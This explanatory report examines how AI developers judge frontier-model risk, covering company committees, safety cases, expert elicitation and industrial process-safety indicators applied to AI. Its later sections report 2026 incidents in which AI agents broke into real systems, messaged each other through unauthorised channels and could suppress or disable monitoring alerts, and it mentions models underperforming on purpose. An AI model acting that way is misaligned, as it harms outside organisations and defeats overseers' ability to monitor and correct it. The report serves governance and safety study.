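| Committee, as at OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, on the committee's advice | A report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards | "Holistic judgment" of capability; safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Written argument, as at Anthropic | The chief executive and a designated safety officer | A risk report with the evidence and reasoning | Benefits that justify the risks; for the industry, Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" for safety |
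| Expert elicitation | Nobody, because the specialists only supply estimates | The specialists' estimates, ranges and reasons | None, because the result is a range of probabilities |

### Company committees

OpenAI's committee is its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. Before a release, staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the group considers the scores but isn't bound by them. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research such as a laboratory study.

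A committee can therefore consider things that a score leaves out, such as the quality of the tests. For example, if staff suspect that a model did badly on purpose, the framework lets them use a cautious upper estimate of its ability instead of the score.

For a model that has crossed a threshold, the group also judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It doesn't define "sufficiently", so one member could accept a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of such harm while another insists on one in a million.

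The group cannot stop a release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group, though the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and may reappoint them.

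At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each risk report and the plans that depend on it. They normally decide first and then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board. But both bodies must explicitly approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

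### Written safety arguments

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It requires the developer to give positive reasons for believing that a model is safe, whereas a trigger based on tests lets the developer treat the model as safe until a result shows otherwise.

Anthropic moved towards this approach in October 2024. Its first policy relied on tests chosen in advance, while its second required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer because nobody could say with confidence how large the buffer should be.

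A safety case usually divides a broad claim into narrower ones that someone can check. For example, a developer might claim that criminals cannot get weapons advice from its model, and support this by showing that only one attempt in ten gets past the model's refusals and that its monitors miss one attempt in five. If the two protections fail independently, 2 percent of attempts succeed. But if every trick that defeats the refusals also hides the request from the monitors, 10 percent succeed. The developer could measure both protections accurately and still underestimate the success rate by a factor of five, so a reviewer has to examine the reasoning as well as the measurements.

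Anthropic now recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. It concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what counts as good risk assessment, and it thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments. It also warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind a safety case. The developer would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

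### Precautionary classifications

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which are protections against weapons misuse and theft of the model, without establishing that the model needed them. Anthropic has since explained that some of its models clearly approached its thresholds but it could not tell whether they had passed them. It applied the safeguards to those models anyway.

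OpenAI made similar decisions that summer. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and then GPT-5 as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that either could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In each case the company acted because it could not rule out the danger. People who disagree about how likely the danger is can still agree to add safeguards when the burden is small compared with the harm. If safeguards are justified whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2 percent, a committee whose estimates range from 10 to 60 percent can add them without settling its dispute. If the required response is a halt, and a halt is justified only above 50 percent, the committee has to decide who is right.

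On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It based this on outside experts' assessments and several days of tests, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). OpenAI stressed that this was a preliminary assessment and not a classification, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports, but it paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

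On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary. Constantin estimated that the company's new monitoring required about 20 percent more computing. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

The wording mattered during those 25 days because the April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. If OpenAI only expects a model to reach that level, it can continue development with extra safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened protections, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated*. When OpenAI announced the Critical finding, it also promised a broad release soon. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to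 limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power.

Neither "cannot rule out" nor "now believe" corresponds to a particular probability. The new evidence might have moved OpenAI's estimate from 20 to 90 percent, or only from 60 to 70. If outsiders knew the actual estimates, they could judge whether the company should have made the finding sooner.

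When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed its biological threshold, it acted as if the model had. It was also unsure about Claude Opus 4.6's research ability, but declared that the model had not crossed the research threshold. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic instead published a sabotage report, which covers similar topics.

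### Anthropic's rewrite of its policy

Acting on precaution gets harder as the required safeguards become more demanding. Anthropic could implement its ASL-3 safeguards, but it doubted that it could meet the requirements for more capable models on its own. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described the highest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

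This was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Another was the "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Because it was unsure itself, its case was weak. It also found that governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in AI safety.

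Anthropic considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so it could easily meet them, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in only two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The other is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Anthropic can still pause at other times. Anthropic also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress on them.

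Critics reply that looser triggers constrain developers less. Anthropic credits the need to comply with the ASL-3 standard for its development of better filters against weapons advice, which supports the critics' view. A precise rule also makes failures visible. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques. A missed deadline is easier to check than whether an argument was "strong", because reviewers can reasonably disagree about an argument's strength.

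The best defence of the change is that a company may avoid declaring that it has crossed a threshold if the consequences are severe. Suppose, using invented figures, that crossing the threshold triggers a light duty that averts 20 percent of the harm from a dangerous model, and that the company admits to crossing nine times in ten. The rule then averts 18 percent of the harm on average. A heavy duty that averts 80 percent does better as long as the company admits to crossing at least 23 percent of the time. A strict rule can therefore avert more harm than a light one even if companies often evade it. It loses this advantage if the company cannot carry out the heavy duty, as Anthropic feared.

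### Rewording the weapons threshold

In May 2026, Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

Words like "help" and "uplift" are a problem because they cover almost any benefit. A March 2025 version referred to models that could substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programmes. Read literally, this could include a model that saves a weapons team a year of reading and paperwork, even if the team still lacks the one specialist it needs to succeed.

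Under the current wording, a model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred leading experts they would otherwise need. The weapon must be able to cause a catastrophe at least comparable to COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so gradual improvements since then still count towards the threshold.

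A model's ability to replace a leading weapons specialist is closer to the danger than its general helpfulness is, but it is harder to test. A researcher can measure general helpfulness by timing a team with and without the model. Testing whether it could replace a specialist would require access to such specialists and a harmless task that demands the same rare skills.

The revision also makes the threshold harder to cross in some cases. A model that halves the time a team needs but cannot replace its specialist would arguably have met the 2025 wording, but it doesn't meet the new one. Anthropic may be right that such a model adds little risk, although faster work could let a team make more attempts. Anthropic made the change seven weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, and it also decides whether its own models have crossed the threshold.

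### Turning expert estimates into risk figures

Structured elicitation asks experts for many small estimates that other people can inspect, instead of a single verdict. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated how AI would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses.

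The study followed the six-step method of Murray and colleagues. It covered ten factors in the attack and used five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two hacking benchmarks. The researchers paired each factor with one benchmark, so each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each factor on each of the five tasks from its benchmark.

Each set of estimates contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts also wrote down their reasons. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and gave a second round of estimates in private. Working alone at the start makes it less likely that everyone will follow the most confident speaker.

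The researchers turned each answer into a probability distribution. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they used a curve whose mean is

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values and *m* is the most likely one. If an expert thinks ten gangs are most likely but allows for anything from 5 to 75, the mean is (5 + 40 + 75)/6, or 20. The small chance of a very large number doubles the average.

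A computer then combined the distributions by simulating a year thousands of times. For each simulated year, it picked one expert at random and used only that expert's estimates, because someone who expects more gangs may also expect them to succeed more often. Suppose one expert predicts 10 gangs with a 5 percent success rate and another predicts 40 gangs with a 20 percent rate. If each gang attacks once, the first expert expects 0.5 successes and the second expects 8, an average of 4.25. Averaging the number of gangs and the success rates separately before multiplying would give only about 3.1.

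The process takes weeks or months of specialists' time, so the researchers used human experts for only one of their nine types of attack. For the others, they asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five simulated experts. Where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

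Oddly, the simulated experts' estimates also implied that giving criminals the best current AI would reduce the expected harm in two types of attack. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' reasoning that such tools would hinder attackers, and partly to ranges that were too narrow. In the example above, narrowing the range to 8 to 12 gangs while keeping the best guess at ten lowers the expected number from 20 to 10.

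The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The figures are more useful for locating disagreements. If two experts' estimates of total harm differ fivefold, the record shows whether they disagree about how many gangs there will be or how often attacks will succeed, and someone can then look for evidence on that point.

### How accurate expert judgment has been

Nobody can easily check whether a company judged a model's risk correctly. If OpenAI adds safeguards to Astra and no disaster follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been that dangerous. Forecasts with a definite outcome are better evidence of how well experts judge AI.

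Experts have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert in its surveys is substantially underestimating AI progress. AISI made the same kind of error when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cyber range.

Forecasters and specialists, by contrast, overestimated AI's effect in the laboratory trial. They expected it to more than double novices' success rate, but the group with AI did no better on the main outcome. One trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that experts can underestimate how quickly models improve while overestimating what people can do with them. A regulator who raised every expert estimate to allow for faster progress would have made the laboratory forecast less accurate.

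Some individual estimates in the cyber study also had problems. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as people might if they knew they were outliers. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across the experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some adjusted their confidence much more than others. This check only compares the experts with each other, and the whole group could be wrong.

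### Consistency and commercial interest

Judgment is most useful when the evidence is varied and changes quickly. A committee can combine a benchmark score, a small trial and a warning from an outside expert, even though there is no formula for weighting them. It can also respond to a new kind of test within days, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra, whereas a legislature might need years to amend a rule.

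The same freedom makes decisions inconsistent. A company could measure the inconsistency by giving two panels the same evidence and comparing their verdicts. If each panel is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 32 percent of cases. Disagreement at that rate would mean that the verdict depends heavily on who is on the panel. The comparison would not detect a bias that both panels share, such as a wish to release the model on time.

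Commercial interest can affect a decision at several stages. OpenAI tells its advisory group to make its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, show that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

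An outside panel, or evaluators who work inside the company but for someone else, would have less reason to favour a release. But they could repeat a decision only if the company kept the full record. For Astra, the record would include the test results, the outside experts' assessments and the version of the framework in force at the time, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework while it assessed the model.

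A company can also limit its own discretion by writing down, before testing, which results would lead to which verdict. The committee could still decide differently if an unexpected finding justified it, but would have to explain in writing why it departed from the plan.

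## Leading and lagging indicators in industrial process safety

Company committees judge both what a model can do and whether its safeguards will work, but compute, benchmarks and uplift trials help only with judging what the model can do. Oil and chemical companies have long experience judging whether safeguards will work. They changed how they measured safety after an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, where the figure that managers watched most closely had been improving.

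### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at the refinery pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Faulty instruments and alarms hid the rising level. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of an old vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

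BP judged safety mainly by its injury rate, the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 employees work in a year. In July 2004, the managers of its Texas City refinery told the head of BP's refining business that their rate was the "best ever". BP's executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because the rate had improved.

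Other figures were getting worse. The annual number of incidents in which material escaped from the equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. If such incidents occur independently, chance alone would almost never produce a rise that large. BP tracked this number but did not use it to manage safety.

The injury rate did not reflect the risk of an explosion because most injuries and most explosions have different immediate causes. People get hurt in falls and vehicle accidents, while explosions result from corrosion, leaks and failed instruments. If a site with 30 injuries a year prevents ten injuries from falls, its rate drops by a third, but its towers are as likely to overflow as before. A death also adds no more to the rate than a cut that needs stitches. Three workers died in accidents at Texas City in 2004, and the site's bonuses still went up.

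The US government used injury rates in much the same way. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, concentrated its inspections on sites with high rates. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, OSHA made only one planned inspection of explosion and release hazards at Texas City, in 1998. After the explosion, it found 301 wilful violations there. The injury rate was in effect a trigger variable for inspections, and it missed the risk at Texas City.

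BP had a better measure, the share of process safety actions that staff completed on time, but removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. The share fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that people shift their effort to whatever earns a reward, though budget cuts may also have contributed. The 95 percent figure may have been too high, because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that staff had marked tasks as complete without doing them properly, including the safety analysis for the trailers where the victims were working.

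Some of the clearest warnings came from employees. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 of them in late 2004 found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". A business plan dated eight days before the explosion contained a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The refinery's record was enough to support that prediction, because 23 workers had died there in 30 years, or about one every 16 months. The employees' fear was more informative because it concerned catastrophes and the condition of the equipment.

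### Leading and lagging indicators

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up, found that injury rates had not predicted process safety at any of the company's five US refineries. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and releases of dangerous material. The panel recommended that BP use both lagging indicators, which show that a safeguard has already failed, and leading indicators, which measure the condition of safeguards before they fail.

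A count of releases is a lagging indicator, and the share of equipment overdue for inspection is a leading one. Lagging indicators prompt a correction only after something has gone wrong. Leading indicators come earlier but are less certain, because a valve can fail the day after it passes inspection.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, combined the two in its 2006 guide *Developing Process Safety Indicators* (HSG254). It calls the approach "dual assurance". Each system for controlling a risk gets a leading indicator, to check that staff are maintaining it, and a lagging indicator, to show whether it works.

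The leading indicator for a tower's high-level alarm could be the share of scheduled tests that staff complete on time. The lagging indicator could be the number of times the liquid passes the alarm level without setting off the alarm. If staff complete every test and the alarm still fails, they are probably testing the wrong thing. A site with overdue tests and no alarm failures may have been lucky.

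### The four tiers of API 754

The Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to write a national standard for such indicators together. The union and two others withdrew from the drafting committee in August 2009, according to API's slides. API published the standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, in April 2010. The current edition, from 2021, sorts indicators into four tiers.

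| Tier | What it measures | Who defines the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | The standard |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | The standard |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems that stopped short of Tiers 1 and 2 | Each company |
| 4 | How well staff maintain and operate the safety systems | Each company |

A release belongs in the first two tiers if it hurts people, affects the community, damages property or exceeds a set quantity, which depends on how dangerous the material is. A large enough release therefore counts even if nobody is hurt.

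Tier 3 covers events like those at the Texas City refinery. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the instrument that measured it. In nearly half of them it had stayed there for more than an hour. The refinery's computers stored these readings, but managers did not review them.

Only Tiers 1 and 2 have standard definitions, because equipment varies too much between refineries for one set of early warnings to suit them all. The American Petroleum Institute's *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (2012) states that companies must use all four tiers but report only the first two publicly. Outsiders can therefore compare companies only on the most lagging measures, taken after material has escaped.

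Those measures are also noisy at a single site. If a refinery's average rises from one Tier 1 event a year to two, it still has about a 41 percent chance of having one or none in the next year. Tier 3 events are more frequent and can reveal a change sooner, but a company can redefine them.

To compare sites of different sizes, API divides the number of Tier 1 and 2 events by hours worked:

rate = events × 200,000 / total hours worked

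A refinery with two events in 4 million hours worked has a rate of 0.1 per 200,000 hours. If it brings in contractors who add 2 million hours, the rate drops to 0.067 even if the equipment and the number of releases are unchanged.

### Hopkins's objection

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, drew a different lesson from the British guide. In a passage that the American Petroleum Institute quoted to the Board, he argued that indicators should measure how well the controls work, and that "whether they be described as lead or lag is ultimately of little consequence".

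The industry's own documents support him. The Chemical Safety Board classes near misses as lagging indicators, but *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide from an industry body called the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), treats Tier 3 as a measure of near misses, and API places that tier towards the leading end of its scale. Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on which event it is compared with. A small release from a failed pipe lags the pipe's failure, but it may come before an explosion.

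API replied that using indicators to prevent harmful releases is what matters, and it kept the scale from most lagging to most leading. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel had a stronger reason to keep the distinction. Major accidents are rare and often have unrelated causes, so past accidents are a poor guide to the next one. Hopkins's point is persuasive for a manager choosing what to monitor, but a trigger also has to take effect before the harm it is meant to prevent, so its designers need to specify which event an indicator should precede.

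### Do small events predict large ones?

*Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, a 2016 article in AIChE's magazine, says that well-chosen indicators will act as a "crystal ball". CCPS training material is more cautious. It teaches companies to test each Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicator for its "leading value", which would be unnecessary if every such indicator predicted accidents.

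The 2005 Texas City disaster fits the idea that small events come before large ones. The vent system that failed had been involved in eight earlier incidents. But looking back from a disaster doesn't show how often similar incidents occur without a disaster following.

Suppose releases are rising at 30 of 100 refineries, and one of those 30 will explode within a year. The dangerous site is among those flagged, but 29 of the 30 warnings are false alarms. The Texas City explosion caused more than $1.5 billion in financial losses, so a one-in-30 chance of a similar explosion is an expected loss of about $50 million, before counting deaths and injuries. That would easily justify a $1 million inspection at each of the 30 sites if inspections prevented even a tenth of such explosions. Closing all 30 for a year would be much harder to justify, since the Texas City refinery alone earned over $1 billion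 in 2004.

Reporting habits also affect incident counts. Managers at Texas City had not recorded three of the eight earlier incidents in any BP database, and according to the site's own plan, staff left some incidents unreported "in fear of consequences". A rising count can therefore mean that equipment is deteriorating or that people have become more willing to report problems, and a rule that penalises high counts discourages reporting.

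### An AI version of the tiers

API's slides suggest that the standard may suit other industries where a loss of containment can cause harm, and AI companies also try to contain something dangerous. The table applies the tiers to AI. Where the last column is marked "original analogy", the comparison comes from the refinery definitions, not from published AI research.

| Tier | AI counterpart | Example | Basis |
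|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm, or loss of a highly dangerous model | Thieves copy the weights of a model that can plan cyber attacks | Original analogy |
| 2 | A containment failure with minor consequences | An AI agent leaves its test environment but reaches nothing important | Original analogy |
| 3 | A challenge to safeguards | A monitor stops an agent that is trying to reach the internet | Original analogy |
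| 4 | The state of the safeguards | The share of staged attacks that a monitor catches | Control indicators in Stelling and colleagues; their place in Tier 4 is an original analogy |

Stolen weights belong in Tier 1 even if the thieves have not used them, because the developer has lost control of something that could do great harm. A large release of toxic gas likewise counts even when the wind carries it away from people.

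AI capability has no tier of its own in this scheme. It is more like a chemical's toxicity, which determines how large a release must be to count as serious but does not indicate the condition of the pipes.

Stelling and colleagues combine measures of capability and containment in a single if-then rule. When a key risk indicator, such as a test score, reaches its threshold, a key control indicator must reach its own. For example, once a model can complete a simulated intrusion, its monitor might have to catch 99 percent of staged attacks. In practice, companies tend to promise future safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, so outsiders have no control threshold to check.

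### Limits of the comparison

Refineries change slowly enough for companies to collect years of comparable data. Even so, when API published its standard in 2010, it did not expect to publish results by company name until it had the data for 2014, because firms needed time to train staff and agree on how to classify events. An AI company may replace both its model and its monitor several times in four years. Each change can alter what counts as a challenge to the safeguards, so a trend across versions may reflect changes in the monitor more than changes in the model.

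AI safeguards also face opponents who adapt. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts in one month to get weapons advice from a model, and its monitor blocks 800. The next month they disguise their requests better, and the monitor blocks only 400 of another 1,000. Successful attempts have risen from 200 to 600, but the Tier 3 count of blocked attempts has halved, which looks like progress.

Pairing indicators, as the British guide recommends, would expose this problem. If testers send 100 staged attempts each month, using the newest disguises they know of, they can see the monitor's catch rate fall from about 80 percent to 40. Their disguises have to be as current as those real attackers use, though, or the measured catch rate will stay high while the monitor misses real attacks.

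Some dangers may give no warning in any tier. Tier 3 records challenges to safeguards, so if a model causes harm by a route nobody has guarded, the danger first appears in Tier 1. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 AI safety benchmarks they reviewed tested only known risks, while two looked for wholly unforeseen ones. Stelling and colleagues write that AI companies may have less chance to learn from accidents than older industries did, because some harms could be irreversible or global.

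The contrast between AI and refineries is smaller than it first appears, because refineries can also overlook serious hazards. In 2003, staff at BP's Texas City refinery assessed the site's 80 greatest accident risks and included neither the unit that later exploded nor its vent system, even though engineers understood the hazard well and BP had records of earlier incidents.

Tier 4 measures suit AI better than event counts, because a company can collect them before releasing a model and again whenever the model or its safeguards change. But they need to record results as well as completed tasks. If a company reports that it tests its monitor every week, it shows only that it ran the tests. The monitor's catch rate on those tests is more useful to a regulator, who could require the company to restrict access to the model whenever the rate falls below a set level.

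## Real-world incident data

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike AISI's hardest simulated network, Hugging Face has security staff and real users. After that, nobody needed a risk model to show that such an intrusion was possible. Incidents are the most direct evidence of harm that a trigger could use, but they are also the most lagging indicators in the oil industry's tiers, and a trigger can use them only if somebody notices them.

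### How an event becomes data

An incident enters the record only if someone detects it, traces it to a model, reports it, classifies it and counts it. Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year. If people detect 60 percent of them, trace half of those to a model and report half of those traced, 15 reach the record. If better logs let investigators trace 80 percent, the count rises to 24, although the danger hasn't changed.

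Tracing an incident to a model can be hard even for the model's developer. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found they had already been revoked. Criminal misuse is harder to trace, because criminals have no reason to reveal which model they used.

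An incident's classification depends on whose description is used. OpenAI describes the main model in the breach as internal and not intended for release. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, refers to an experimental model that OpenAI "released". Anyone who relied on the press release would wrongly record the breach as a failure of a released product.

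### Public databases and reporting laws

Public databases draw mainly on news reports. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from anyone and covers alleged harms and near harms involving AI. The OECD's monitor collects news stories automatically and separates incidents, where AI led to harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could have. Both can include events that no law requires anyone to report, but they miss anything that stays private. Reporting laws can require disclosure of private information, but only about the events they define.

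| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury caused by loss of control or by unauthorised access to model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
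| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, in terms close to California's | 72 hours |

Under California's law, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less damage than that. It could qualify under the law only as deception, and only if the agents' behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgment.

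The EU definition is broader, and the code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models on the European market, and OpenAI kept the main model internal. The duties could still apply because agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part in the incident.

Companies' own documents add definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's practices under laws such as the EU's and notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The same incident could therefore matter under only one of the two documents.

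### Three disclosures in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents through an unauthorised channel. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

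The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

The agents reached dozens of servers and obtained limited private data. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets.

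Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered the incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's account starts with its internal alarm. Both could be partly right if the alarm revealed a problem inside OpenAI and contact with Hugging Face revealed where the agents had gone. A reporting deadline that runs from "discovery" would need to specify which of these events counts.

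OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained several hundred rows of data from a company's database. In another, a model's malicious software ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left a connection open. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

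The third disclosure concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Medicare's statistics portal on 19 June, Canberra time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of runs, but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

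The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had accessed patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still called the breach "obviously unacceptable", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

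| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | By 11 July | From April | 19 June |
| Developer made the connection | 20 July | 24 July | By 12 August |
| Developer notified those affected | By 21 July | 27 July, with one organisation not yet reached | 10 September |
| Developer's role became public | 21 July | 30 July | 24 September |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and at least 29 more to report it. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have cut the total delay from 83 days to about 57. Only better monitoring could have shortened the time before discovery.

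### How many incidents there were

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but had told investigators of more than 80. These allegations are untested, and the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Inc. Russia reports that, according to the state, OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations of intrusions by its agents, and that most of the cases had not been public.

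In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. This figure and the 80 probably measure different things, because companies can investigate many events that turn out to be harmless.

Even a well-documented event can be counted in more than one way. Anthropic's disclosure could count as three incidents, for the three organisations, or as six, for the six runs. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident or as 17,600 unauthorised actions. Whether a trigger set at "five incidents a year" fires would depend on the unit chosen. The unit may also affect penalties, because California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The total would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents were one violation, and $88 million if each of the 17,600 actions were.

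On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's website for confidential information. A company called Trajectory Labs had given them an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post relaying a report by the news site BleepingComputer, says that Epoch AI itself noticed the activity and then logged 36,411 requests to a decoy in three hours. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

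According to the lawsuit, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported earlier that month that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is closer than the Medicare breach to the deception covered by California's reporting law, even though it doesn't seem to have harmed anyone outside the company.

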